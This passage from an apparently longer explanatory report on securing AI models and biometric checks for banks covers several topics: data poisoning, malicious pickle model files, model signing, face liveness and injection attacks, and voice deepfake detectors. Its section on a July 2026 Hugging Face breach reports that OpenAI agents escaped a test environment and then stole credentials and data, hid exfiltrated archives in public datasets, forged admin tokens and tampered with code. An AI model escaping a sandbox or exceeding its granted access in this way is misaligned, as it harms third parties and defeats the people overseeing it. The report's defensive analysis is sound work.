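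If 6.5% of well-timed edits survive, as the Wikipedia estimate suggests, an attacker would need about 3,850 attempts to get 250 into the English copy, and pages of random tokens would attract attention. Setting up 250 web pages and hoping a crawler collects them would be easier, but the attacker could not be sure the pages would pass the laboratory's filters.

### Model files that run code

A model file can do harm before anyone gives the model an input. Most machine-learning software uses the programming language Python, which has a built-in format called pickle for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Those instructions can call other functions on the computer, so a malicious file can run a program as soon as someone loads it. PyTorch, one of the main machine-learning frameworks, has long used pickle to save weights.

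If an engineer at the bank downloaded a face-recognition model in this format, loading it could send customers' photographs to an attacker, even if the bank encrypts them at rest.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for download, developed a format called Safetensors that removes the instructions. The file starts with a plain list of its tables of weights, giving each one's name, number type, dimensions and position. The rest of the file contains only numbers. The loading software copies them into memory and can check that the list is consistent. For instance, a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights at two bytes each must occupy exactly 2 million bytes.

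A valid safetensors file can still contain altered weights, because an attacker can insert a backdoor into a model and save it in that format. The model also needs other files, including settings and sometimes a custom program that defines its structure. If the user's software runs that program, the safetensors format offers no protection against malicious code in it.

Loading pickle files with software that permits only a short list of functions makes them less dangerous. PyTorch made this the default in January 2025. Some legitimate models need functions outside the list, so users have a reason to turn the restriction off. In a 2025 paper on a tool called PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues reported that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that restricted loading failed for 15% of those. They also found that scanners, which search model files for suspicious instructions,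 missed some malicious files and flagged some harmless ones.

### How signing a model works

Signatures give stronger protection than published hashes, but developers often find signing keys troublesome, because they have to store them safely for years and tell users which ones to trust. Sigstore, a free service for signing software, replaces the long-lived key with a login. For a model, the process goes roughly like this:

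1. A program computes a hash of every file in the model and writes the names and hashes in a list, called a manifest.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys. The developer logs in through an identity provider, such as the company's email system.
3. Sigstore issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to that identity. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest with the private key and then deletes the key.
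5. Sigstore records the signature and the time in a permanent public log.
6. A user who downloads the model recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. The user's software then checks the signature, the identity on the certificate, and the log entry showing that the developer signed while the certificate was valid.

The last step takes some time for a large model. One processor core hashing 2 gigabytes per second would need about 17 minutes for 2 terabytes, though several cores can share the work if the model is stored in pieces.

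The user also has to know which identity to expect. An attacker can log in under their own name, sign a poisoned copy of a well-known model and publish it with a valid signature. Software that checks only whether the signature is valid would not detect this. Developers who check the public log can notice signatures that someone else has made in their name.

A signed model can also come with a signed record of its provenance, meaning how it was made. The record might give the hashes of the training data, the version of the training code and the model that the developer started from. Ideally the system that runs the training writes and signs this record, so that an engineer cannot type in a false one. If somebody later discovers that a dataset was poisoned, the developer can search the records for its hash to find every model trained on it.

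Outsiders can rarely check such a record by repeating the work, because training a large model again costs too much and small differences in how chips do arithmetic usually produce slightly different weights. Outsiders therefore have to trust the system that signed the record, much as a laboratory's key service relies on a chip's attestation.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025, and the chip company Nvidia began signing the models in its catalogue that year. A signature is of little use until the software that loads models checks it automatically, as the unused hashes for FaceScrub and PubFig showed.

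### The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face would be an obvious place to alter models and datasets, because so many developers download from it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) gained access to part of its production systems. OpenAI had been testing two of its models on cybersecurity problems, and the agents escaped from the test environment and searched for material that would help solve the problems. They got into Hugging Face with leaked passwords and a malicious dataset that its servers processed.

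OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 servers that process datasets and took full control of at least one underlying machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and read parts of private datasets. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) states that the company found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications that users host on the site). It also states that the company had verified that its published software packages and container images were clean. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run.

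According to OpenAI, one of the agents encrypted a 16-megabyte private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset repository. Others used a public dataset to send commands to the servers they controlled and to collect the results. The agents used these uploads to move stolen data and run the attack, which is different from altering pictures or weights that other people rely on.

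The agents came closer to altering Hugging Face's own software. On 13 July they changed a private code repository and proposed adding the change to the main version, which triggered an automatic process that ran some of their code. OpenAI reports that the proposal was closed and the altered copy deleted before the change reached any released product.

#### How firm the finding is

Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models and datasets, but used the stronger wording "verified clean" only for its own packages and images. In its disclosure, the company explained that it ran an AI model over a log of more than 17,000 events to build a timeline of the attack, identify the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoy activity. It did not explain how it checked the public models and datasets, and a log would show that an attacker had changed a file only if the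 change left a record.

Later evidence supports the reconstruction. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in. The companies could then compare records from both ends of the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem, and Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Both companies have an interest in the damage being small, but either would find it hard to hide a change that the other had recorded.

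Hashes could show whether some of the files were altered. Hugging Face displays a SHA-256 hash for each large file it hosts. If the company has a list of these hashes from before 11 July, stored where the agents could not reach it, it can recompute the hashes and compare them with the list to find any file altered directly in storage.

This comparison would not detect a new version that an attacker uploaded in the normal way from a stolen account, because the site would compute a new hash that matched the new file. The risk was real, because on 10 July an agent had found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could make changes. To tell a hostile update from a genuine one, Hugging Face would have to ask the account's owner or check a signature made outside the site. Developers who had recorded the hash of an earlier version and kept requesting that version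 would have been safe.

OpenAI kept a local store of approved software for its test machines. An agent exploited a flaw in the store to save a container image of its choosing under the name of a trusted one. A machine that requested the trusted image by name could then have received and run the wrong program, though OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Requesting the image by its hash would have blocked the swap, because the substitute's hash would not have matched.

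A signature check would also have rejected the substitute, as long as the agents did not have the signing key. In the same series of events, they stole a different key, which the store used to sign administrators' access tokens, and made themselves administrators with it. Sigstore's keys are temporary, so there is much less to steal, but an attacker who takes over a developer's login can still sign a model in that developer's name.

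## Telling a live face from a copy in remote identity checks

Hashes and signatures protect files that somebody has already approved. When a new customer sends a bank a selfie, the bank has no approved version to compare it with. It has to use the picture and what it can learn about the phone to decide whether a live person was in front of the camera.

The face matcher cannot make this decision. It turns each picture x into a list of numbers f(x) and measures how closely two lists agree, often with the formula

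s = f(x) · f(y) / (|f(x)| |f(y)|)

which equals 1 if the lists point in the same direction. If s is above a threshold, the matcher concludes that both pictures show the same person. Developers train it to give the same answer in poor light or with a cheap camera, so it learns to ignore much of what distinguishes a photograph from a face. A good photograph of the customer is a good likeness and scores highly. A better matcher may even be easier to fool in this way, because it can recognise the customer in a worse print.

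Face matchers are good at telling different people apart. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that in a test by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), 63% of systems rejected random impostors more than 99.99% of the time. Impostors from the same demographic group as their victim succeeded ten times as often. But this part of the test only compared pictures of different people.

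Standards bodies call it a presentation attack when someone shows a camera a photograph, screen or mask to mislead the system. The bank defends against this with presentation attack detection, usually known as a liveness check.

### Signals of a live face

Liveness checks use several signals, each suited to different copies.

| Signal | What the software examines | What it is meant to catch |
|---|---|---|
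| Texture | Fine detail, such as skin pores, ink dots or a screen's pixel grid | Prints and screens |
| Depth | The shape of the face, from a depth sensor or from how the view changes as the phone moves | Flat pictures |
| Reflected light | How the surface reflects infrared light or coloured flashes from the phone's screen | Prints, screens and some masks |
| Movement | Blinking, small head movements, or slight colour changes with the pulse | Still photographs and rigid masks |
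| Challenge and response | Whether the person follows an unpredictable instruction, such as turning their head | Recordings made in advance |

None of these checks is enough alone. A video of the customer can pass a blink check, and a mask can pass a depth check. Real-time face-swapping software can pass a check that asks for specific movements, because a live person is making them.

Active checks ask the user to do something, while passive checks use an ordinary picture or video. Passive checks are quicker for users and can run on a server, but they have less data to analyse. Depth sensors and infrared lights help only if the user's phone has them.

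### Error rates by attack type

The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 defines two error measures. Suppose the software gives each session a score that rises with suspicion, and rejects any session that scores T or more. For attacks of type k,

APCER_k(T) = type-k attacks scoring below T / all type-k attacks

BPCER(T) = genuine sessions scoring T or above / all genuine sessions

APCER, the attack presentation classification error rate, is the miss rate for one type of attack. BPCER, the bona fide presentation classification error rate, is the false alarm rate. Raising T lets in more attacks and rejects fewer honest customers.

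The standard separates attack types because an average depends on how many of each the laboratory tried. Suppose the laboratory shows the bank's check 600 printed photographs, 360 screens and 40 silicone masks, and the check misses three photographs, three screens and 38 masks. The overall miss rate is only 4.4% (44 of 1,000 attacks), but the rate for masks is 95%, and a fraudster who discovers this will use masks.

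Certification rules allow a fair number of attacks to succeed. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in, has used limits of 15% and 7% for two levels of certification, according to the revision history in its *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025). These limits apply to attacks that get past the whole system, including the matcher. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of success, an attacker with five tries before a lockout would succeed about 30% of the time. At 15%, this rises to about 56%. Real attempts are not independent, since a mask that fails once will probably fail again.

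### NIST's 2023 evaluation

The main historical baseline is *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023). NIST tested 82 algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 pictures of attacks and 21,000 genuine ones. The attacks fell into nine publicly documented categories, but NIST described only those that several developers could already detect well. It kept the others secret to discourage developers from tuning their products to the test.

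All of the algorithms NIST tested were passive and worked only from images, mostly single photographs. NIST ran them on its own computers, so the test involved no live users, special sensors or challenges.

The table shows the best result for each type of impersonation attack. The best algorithm often differs by row and column.

| Attack type | Attack pictures | Attacks missed while rejecting 1% of genuine pictures | Genuine pictures rejected while missing 1% of attacks |
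|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph or screen | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% |
| The same, in close-up | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% |
| Type 1 (undisclosed) | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% |
| Type 4 (undisclosed) | 619 | 13% | 20.0% |
| Type 7 (undisclosed) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

These are the best results, and the other algorithms did much worse. On Type 1, the tenth-place algorithm missed 47% of attacks and the 40th-place one missed 90%. The perfect score on silicone masks is less certain than it looks. Even if the 207 trials were independent, an algorithm with a true miss rate of 1.4% would have no misses about one time in 20. The uncertainty is greater than that because the pictures show the same few masks and so are not independent.

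An algorithm from the Spanish company Alice Biometrics closely resembles the invented example above. It missed none of the printed photographs and screens, but it missed 52% of Type 1 attacks and 56% of Type 4. To miss only 1% of Type 1 attacks, it would have had to reject every genuine picture.

The close-up results suggest that some algorithms relied partly on the edges of the photograph or the hands holding it. One algorithm, from the French company Idemia, detected every ordinary print and screen but missed 2.8% of the close-ups.

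The last column of the table makes the algorithms look better than they would in practice, because NIST chose a separate threshold for each attack type, while a bank has to choose one threshold without knowing which attack is coming. An algorithm from the Taiwanese company Cyberlink could limit its misses on Type 7 to 1% while rejecting only 1.2% of genuine pictures. Limiting misses to 1% on Type 1 or Type 4 meant rejecting 20.7%, so a bank that wanted the same protection against all three would have to reject at least that many.

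Ngan and colleagues added up the scores of four of the better algorithms, which cut misses on Type 1 from 7% to 0.4% but on Type 4 only from 13% to 10%. They picked the four after seeing how each had performed on the same pictures, so a bank choosing in advance might do less well. The bank would also have to buy four products, which would take about 11 seconds per picture if run one after another on NIST's server.

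Some algorithms made far fewer errors with a video than with a photograph from the same session, but others made more. There were only 79 videos of impersonation attacks, too few to show whether video helps.

### Government tests with live users

DHS has run two rounds of liveness tests at a facility in Maryland that are closer to what a bank's customers experience. Volunteers used each active product on a phone, and testers attacked it in person. The passive products processed pictures and videos DHS had already collected.

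The first round tested six active and 15 passive systems with about 660 volunteers. Two systems of each kind stopped every attack. One system missed 88% of attacks with screens and printouts, though the median was 2%. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports that active systems wrongly rejected between 3.5% and 58.6% of honest users, so none met the 3% benchmark. Nine of the 15 passive systems met it.

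DHS repeated the exercise in 2025 with six active and 12 passive systems, and published the results in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, only one passive system, from Paravision, met the threshold for missed attacks. It missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. Three active systems also met that threshold. One of them, from Idemia, met the threshold in every category, missing 3.3% of attacks and rejecting 4.8% of genuine users in transactions averaging 23 seconds.

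Another active system, from the company Identy.io, accepted no attacks. The company's announcement, *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), also reports that several rivals failed against the simplest class of attack. The Identy.io system rejected about 6% of genuine users on iPhone, above the 5% limit, and 3.4% on Android.

Paravision (2026) announced that its product had outperformed the best active system in both security and user experience. On missed attacks, this claim holds against Idemia's system but not Identy.io's. The comparison is also uneven because the active systems had to deal with users who had trouble handling their phones, while the passive ones received finished recordings.

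A system that stops difficult attacks may still miss easy ones. DHS sorted its test attacks into three classes, from A, the simplest, to C, which requires specialised equipment and considerable resources. Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track* reports that the company Aware entered one active and one passive system. The active system blocked every attack in classes A and B, and the passive one blocked every attack in class C. Neither had a perfect record overall, so the active system must have missed some class C attacks, and the passive one some attacks in class A or B.

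The newer results are better than NIST's in some respects, but they do not measure progress because the products, attacks and thresholds were all different. They do show that a bank can now buy a check that stops nearly all the physical copies in a serious test, although it could also easily buy a poor one.

### Whom the checks wrongly reject

Age made the clearest difference in the first DHS round. Active systems failed 9% of users aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 or over. The gap was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 combinations of active system and phone type.

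If 30% of the bank's customers are 46 or over, that group would make up nearly half of those wrongly rejected at these rates. Some of the gap may come from people struggling with the instructions or the camera, rather than from the software mistaking older faces for masks, because DHS counted a session as a wrongful rejection if the system gave no response. If so, clearer instructions and more time might help more than retraining the model.

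The first round found no consistent difference by gender, race or skin tone among active systems. For each demographic group, one or two of the 15 passive systems performed significantly differently. In NIST's 2023 evaluation, Ngan and colleagues set each algorithm's threshold so that it rejected about 3% of pictures of white men, then looked at the rejection rates for five other groups. The results were similar: rates varied between algorithms, but no group did badly across all of them.

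This is reassuring about the technology in general but much less so about any particular product, because the bank's customers will use one system, which may have a large gap. Testing it requires many people. In a group of 60 volunteers with a true error rate of 5%, the laboratory expects three errors but could easily see one or six by chance.

Biometric Update reports that error rates in the first round also varied significantly between smartphones, both for honest users and for attacks. A bank that tests only on recent, expensive phones may not notice that customers with cheaper ones keep failing the check.

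### Video that never passes through the camera

All of these tests are designed for attackers who put something in front of a camera. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds the bank's software a recording or a deepfake, which the software treats as live video. A common method is to use a virtual camera, a program that appears to other software as a physical camera. Such programs also have ordinary uses, such as adding effects to video calls.

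A liveness check can miss an injected video because many of the signs it relies on, such as glare, paper texture and a screen's pixel grid, appear when a camera films a print or a display. An injected video of a real face has none of these. In a talk reported in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*, Kévin Carta of the French test laboratory CLR Labs pointed out that good liveness checks recognise screens easily, which gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

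A perfect score in a presentation attack test is therefore weak evidence of protection against injection attacks. NIST left injection attacks out of its evaluation. The ISO/IEC 30107 standards also exclude them, according to *Biometric data injection attack detection* (CEN/TS 18099, 2024), a technical specification from the European standards committee CEN.

Defenders can look for signs of forgery in the video or check how it reached the system. Deepfake detectors look for forgery, but they often perform worse on fakes made with software not represented in their training data. ISO is preparing a separate standard for testing these detectors, *Information technology — Biometric deepfake attack detection — Testing and reporting*.

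#### Detecting virtual cameras

A detector that looks for the route by which a fake enters the check doesn't need to judge how realistic the fake is. In *Virtual camera detection*, Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues (2025) built such a detector for checks that run in a web browser. The web page sends the camera several requests to change its settings, and a model examines how the camera responds rather than the picture. Physical cameras usually take longer to adjust than software does.

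The researchers, who work for the Kazakh identity-verification company Verigram, used 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks, and kept a fifth of the data for testing. Given one attack and one genuine session, their models would rate the attack as more suspicious more than 90% of the time. This is a good result on a common summary measure, but the error rates at particular thresholds are much less encouraging.

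| Attacks missed | Genuine users rejected |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 1% | 68.3% |
| 0.1% | 91.7% |

The last row means little because the test set had only about 560 attacks, and 0.1% of those is about half an attack. Even at the first row's error rates, with 100 attacks in a million sessions, as in the earlier example, the bank would catch 90 and wrongly flag about 146,000 customers. Only about one alarm in 1,600 would be real.

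Kurmankhojayev and colleagues recommend using the detector as one of several layers and report better performance with a larger dataset. Adding layers catches more attacks but also rejects more genuine users. If a liveness check independently rejects 5% of genuine users, about 19% will fail the liveness check, the detector or both.

The model may work worst for people with unusual equipment. The dataset had 225 attacks but only nine genuine sessions from computers running Linux, so the model had few examples of how a genuine Linux user's camera behaves.

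#### Device attestation and signed capture

If the bank has its own app, it can ask for stronger evidence through device attestation, which works much as it does on servers. Secure hardware in the phone signs a statement that the operating system is an approved one, and the bank can also check that its app is unmodified. These checks make it harder to insert a false camera, which usually requires changing the operating system or the app.

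Signed capture protects the video as well. If x is the video, H a hash function, n a random number that the bank has just sent and K a private key inside the phone, the phone returns

σ = Sign_K(H(x), n)

If an attacker replaces the video on its way to the bank, or resends last week's session, the signature check fails.

The signature can only reveal changes made to the video after it was signed. If the app signs whatever video the operating system supplies, an attacker who controls the operating system can supply a deepfake and get a valid signature. Ideally, the camera or a protected part of the processor that receives its data directly would sign the video. Even then, an attacker could hold a photograph up to the camera and the video would be validly signed, so the bank still needs the liveness check.

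Both measures exclude some honest customers, because older phones may lack the necessary hardware and phones with modified software will fail attestation. A laptop's browser and webcam usually offer nothing comparable, so a bank that accepts them as an alternative also gives attackers a way to avoid both measures.

There is little public evidence on how often attestation and signed capture stop injection attacks. CEN's specification provides none, because it excludes cryptographic features from its scope.

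#### Injection tests

CEN/TS 18099 provides a method for testing injection detection. A laboratory combines different ways of inserting video with different kinds of false video, and also checks that the product accepts genuine users. It rates attacks by the effort they take, including time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product. This is more informative than a miss rate alone, because an attack that takes a specialist several weeks is less of a threat to the bank than one anybody can download.

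CEN approved the specification for provisional use in October 2024, and laboratories are still adopting it. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the American laboratory iBeta began offering tests against it in 2026 and that ISO plans to publish an international equivalent in 2027. The ISO standard builds on the European one and will probably give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect and block, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*.

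Few results are public so far. In October 2026 a product from Idemia blocked every attack in an assessment by the laboratory BixeLab. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, describes the providers with confirmed compliance as an exclusive group. A clean result shows that the product withstood the attacks the laboratory tried at the time. It is weaker evidence that the product would withstand attackers who can keep trying, especially if they have copied the liveness model from the app and can practise on it.

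European rules may soon produce more evidence. Singal (2026), in *QTSPs face end-2026 deadline for biometric attack testing under eIDAS*, reports that qualified trust service providers, which EU law recognises as issuers of digital certificates and similar credentials, have until the end of 2026 to meet new testing rules. The rules cover presentation attacks, injection attacks and the accuracy of the face matcher. The company in the Spanish case also issues digital certificates. Testing only for presentation attacks could miss face-changing software like the suspect's.

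## Detecting synthetic and replayed voices

When a customer phones the bank, speaker verification software can compare the caller's voice with an earlier recording of the customer. Much as in face matching, a model turns each recording into a list of numbers, and the caller passes if the two lists are similar enough.

The simplest attack is replay, in which a fraudster plays a recording of the customer. The bank can make this harder by asking for a random phrase, but the fraudster can respond with synthetic speech. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, describes two main ways to produce it. Text-to-speech turns typed words into speech, while voice conversion makes one person's speech sound like another's. Recent systems need only a few seconds of the victim's speech, according to Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) in *ASVspoof 5*, a report on the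 latest in a series of public competitions in detecting fake speech.

Like a face matcher, a speaker matcher tends to accept a good imitation, because it has to tolerate colds and bad phone lines. In an earlier overview of the competition, also titled *ASVspoof 5*, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024) report that their matcher had an error rate of about 5% when telling real people apart, and much higher error rates against synthetic voices.

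### From sound to score

The bank therefore needs a second model, called a countermeasure, to judge whether the speech is genuine. RawNet2, a standard design, takes four seconds of sound, measured 16,000 times a second, so its input is a list of 64,000 numbers. Twenty filters separate the sound into frequency bands. Six blocks of layers then pick out patterns in short stretches of speech, another layer combines these stretches in order, and the last layers produce a score. A high score means the recording resembles the genuine examples in the training data more than the fake ones.

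The model learns which cues to use without developers specifying them. It may learn to recognise faint distortions from a vocoder, the part of many speech generators that produces the final sound wave. In a replay, it may detect the sound of a loudspeaker or a second room. Most of the best recent countermeasures start from a large model already trained on ordinary speech, such as wav2vec 2.0, and train it further on genuine and fake recordings.

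The bank now has two scores, a for how well the voice matches and c for how genuine it sounds. Averaging them is risky. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, and a cloned voice gets a = 0.98 and c = 0.30, while a customer with a cold gets a = 0.66 and c = 0.62. The clone and the customer both average 0.64. Taking the lower of the two scores instead gives 0.30 for the clone and 0.62 for the customer, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them.

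One of the leading teams in ASVspoof 5 used this rule. Another used

s = c^1000 × a

which gives the countermeasure something close to a veto. If c is 0.9999, the final score is about a tenth lower than a, but if c is 0.99, it is practically zero.

### Equal error rates and costs

Researchers often summarise a countermeasure's performance by its equal error rate. Suppose a laboratory tests ten genuine recordings, which score 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9 and 10, and ten fakes, which score 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 8. The countermeasure accepts any recording that scores at least a threshold T.

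| Threshold T | Genuine rejected | Fakes accepted | Cost if β = 1.9 | Cost if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 60% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 0.39 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 20% | 20% | 0.58 | 2.20 |
| 7 | 30% | 10% | 0.67 | 3.10 |

At a threshold of 6, both error rates are 20%, so this is the equal error rate. The equal error rate is convenient for comparing systems, but a bank has no particular reason to choose that threshold, because the two kinds of error cost it different amounts and genuine callers far outnumber fraudsters.

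The last two columns take this into account. They use the formula that ASVspoof 5 adopted as its main measure:

cost(T) = βF(T) + M(T), where β = k_F(1 − p) / (k_M p)

Here F is the false alarm rate, M the miss rate, p the expected share of fakes, and k_F and k_M the penalties for one false alarm and one miss. (ASVspoof swaps the terms "miss" and "false alarm".) Accepting every recording scores 1, so a countermeasure has to score below 1 to be useful.

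The organisers assumed that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine recording. This gives β = 1.9, and the best threshold in the example is 5. Suppose instead that a bank receives 100 fakes in a million calls, and that accepting one is 1,000 times as bad as rejecting a genuine customer. Then β is about 10 and the best threshold is 3. This threshold lets through 60% of the fakes, so the bank would need a much better countermeasure.

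### The ASVspoof competitions

The first ASVspoof competition, in 2015, tested text-to-speech and voice conversion, and the second, in 2017, tested replay. The third, in 2019, covered all three, added speech generated by neural networks, and used replays in simulated rooms. The recordings were still relatively free of noise and compression, according to *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), a report on the fourth edition. That edition used speech sent over telephone and internet connections and recordings replayed in real rooms, and it added a deepfake task without a speaker matcher.

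Earlier editions of ASVspoof used about 100 speakers, recorded in studio conditions. For ASVspoof 5, held in 2024, the organisers used audiobook readings that almost 2,000 people recorded with their own equipment. They divided the speakers into three sets. One group of contributors built speech generators from the first set, and the organisers used the resulting fakes to train trial detectors. A second group tuned its generators on the second set, checking them against the trial detectors and a speaker matcher, and then cloned voices from the third set.

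Some of the fakes also went through filters designed to mislead the countermeasure or the matcher. The organisers compressed part of the test data, sometimes with neural networks. They did not include replay, so the results do not show how well the systems would detect it.

Fifty-three teams took part. In the closed condition they could train their countermeasures only on the organisers' data, while in the open condition they could also use outside data and pre-trained speech models.

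| Countermeasure | Equal error rate | Lowest possible cost | Cost at the threshold set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 (baseline) | 36.0% | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| AASIST (baseline) | 29.1% | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Best closed entry | 8.6% | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Best open entry | 2.6% | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Third open entry | 3.4% | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The two baselines had done well on earlier editions. The best open entry made far fewer errors, but its last figure is as bad as accepting everything. The organisers' threshold assumed that each score was a log-likelihood ratio,

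s = log(P(recording | genuine) / P(recording | fake))

For such scores, the rule that minimises expected loss is to accept a recording if s is above −log β, about −0.64 here. The winner's scores ran from 0 to 1, so this rule would have accepted every recording. Wang and colleagues largely fixed this by converting the scores with a simple formula. A bank would have to adjust its scores similarly, using recordings of its own calls, before it could rely on any threshold.

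Even after that adjustment, most alarms would be false, because fakes are rare. At an error rate of 2.6%, the bank would wrongly flag about 26,000 customers in a million calls.

When teams combined a countermeasure with a speaker matcher, the best open entry scored under 0.08 on a similar measure, where lower is better. The organisers' matcher alone scored 0.69. Adding the AASIST baseline countermeasure to that matcher only lowered the score to 0.68, so a weak countermeasure gives very little protection.

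In the closed condition, the hardest attack to detect came from MaryTTS, an old system that joins snippets of recorded speech, while two recent voice-cloning systems were among the easiest. Countermeasures trained mostly on neural fakes may have missed the MaryTTS attack because the snippets are real speech. In the open condition, MaryTTS was among the easiest to detect.

### Speech from outside the competitions

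Müller, Czempin and colleagues (2022), in *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?*, collected genuine and fake recordings of 58 celebrities and politicians from the internet. On this dataset, called In-the-Wild, detectors trained on data from the ASVspoof 2019 competition had equal error rates about 200 to 1,000 percent higher than on the competition's test set, and many did no better than guessing.

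Two years later, *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported a similar result from a larger collection. The collection contained 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages, mostly from recordings that people had submitted or flagged as possible fakes during 2024. The researchers scored each detector by how often it rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine recording, so guessing would score 50%. Three open-source audio detectors had scored close to 100% on earlier tests, but their scores fell by an average of 48%, to about the level of guessing.

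Commercial detectors did better, though none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026). The test may have favoured them, because when a recording's origin was unclear, Chandra and colleagues labelled it fake only if they could hear signs of AI and at least two commercial detectors agreed. However, people tend to submit recordings they find hard to judge, so the collection is probably harder to classify than a bank's ordinary calls.

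The leading ASVspoof 5 entries had the same problem. After the competition, Wang and colleagues tested four of the top five open entries on other datasets. Their equal error rates were 3–4% on ASVspoof 5, but 10–27% on the 2015, 2019 and 2021 competition data and 7–15% on In-the-Wild. The earlier competitions used older speech generators, so better fakes cannot explain the higher error rates on their data.

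The newest test is harder still. *VoxENES 2026* (Sharma and Wang, 2026) tested eight existing detectors on English and Spanish speech from ten generators, most of them released or updated in 2025. The best detector had an equal error rate of 29%, and four had rates of 47% or more. No detector got below 41% on the voice-conversion system Seed-VC. The detectors were published research models used without further training, so a regularly updated commercial product might do better.

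### Why detectors fail on unfamiliar speech

A detector can learn any difference between the genuine and fake recordings in its training data, including accidental ones. If the fakes have less silence at the beginning, for example, the detector can score well by measuring silence. This rule is useless on another dataset and may even be backwards. One detector in the VoxENES test had an equal error rate of 58%, so it tended to rate fakes as more genuine than real speech. To remove one such clue, the ASVspoof 5 organisers cut the silence from the beginning and end of their test recordings.

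A real sign of synthesis may appear in the output of only one kind of generator. *AUDDT* (2025) reports that a detector averaged 71% accuracy across many collections of fake speech but was close to chance on SpoofCeleb, which uses recordings made outside studios. The results suggest that existing detectors rely on traces of vocoders and neural compression.

Such traces are becoming less reliable because genuine speech can contain them too. Neural compression and software that cleans up noisy speech both rebuild the sound, and Wang and colleagues warn that the result can resemble a fake. A customer whose phone improves call quality in this way might be more likely to fail the check.

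Compression can also erase the traces. For the best detector in Sharma and Wang's test, MP3 compression raised the equal error rate from 27% to 48%. Limiting the sound to the narrow frequency range of a traditional phone line raised it only to 30%. The rate fell to as little as 17% when Sharma and Wang added white noise, but they added it only to the fakes, so the detector may have been responding to the noise.

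Live calls are a further problem because most detectors expect a complete recording. There has been little research on detecting fakes while someone is still speaking, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026).

### Whether new training examples help

More training examples of the same kind help very little. Müller and colleagues expanded their best detector's training set with the rest of the ASVspoof 2019 data, which came from the same collection of speakers. The detector's equal error rate on In-the-Wild stayed at about 33%.

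More varied training examples can help a great deal, though unevenly. Wang and colleagues trained one detector on several combinations of ASVspoof data and tested it on 14 datasets, including Codecfake and Sonar, two other collections of fake speech. The table gives some of the equal error rates.

| Test data | Trained on ASVspoof 5 | Trained on 5 and 2015 | Trained on 5, 2015 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
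| In-the-Wild | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 10.6% | 12.2% | 11.7% |
| Codecfake | 21.7% | 25.9% | 25.1% |
| Sonar | 25.6% | 15.5% | 25.6% |
| All 14 datasets pooled | 15.2% | 12.7% | 14.1% |

When trained on ASVspoof 2019 alone, the detector had an error rate of 10.7% on In-the-Wild, so the newer examples made a large difference there. But no combination worked well on every test, and adding the 2019 data to the other two made the pooled result worse. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025), adding ASVspoof 5 data likewise improved results on some tests but worsened them on others, including ASVspoof 5 itself.

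Chandra and colleagues also retrained the open-source detectors on field recordings, using 60% of their collection for training and the rest for testing. The detectors improved but remained less accurate than human forensic analysts. The training and test recordings all came from 2024, so this does not show how well the retrained detectors would detect speech from the next year's generators.

None of these studies tracked how long an improvement lasts. The closest evidence comes from two detectors trained on ASVspoof 5 data. In the VoxENES test, against generators mostly from 2025, their equal error rates were 29% and 52%. Some of that error may be due to different speakers, languages and recording conditions. Still, a bank would be unwise to assume that one round of retraining will protect it for even a year, and it should test the detector on each important new generator as it appears.

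### Rules for voice checks

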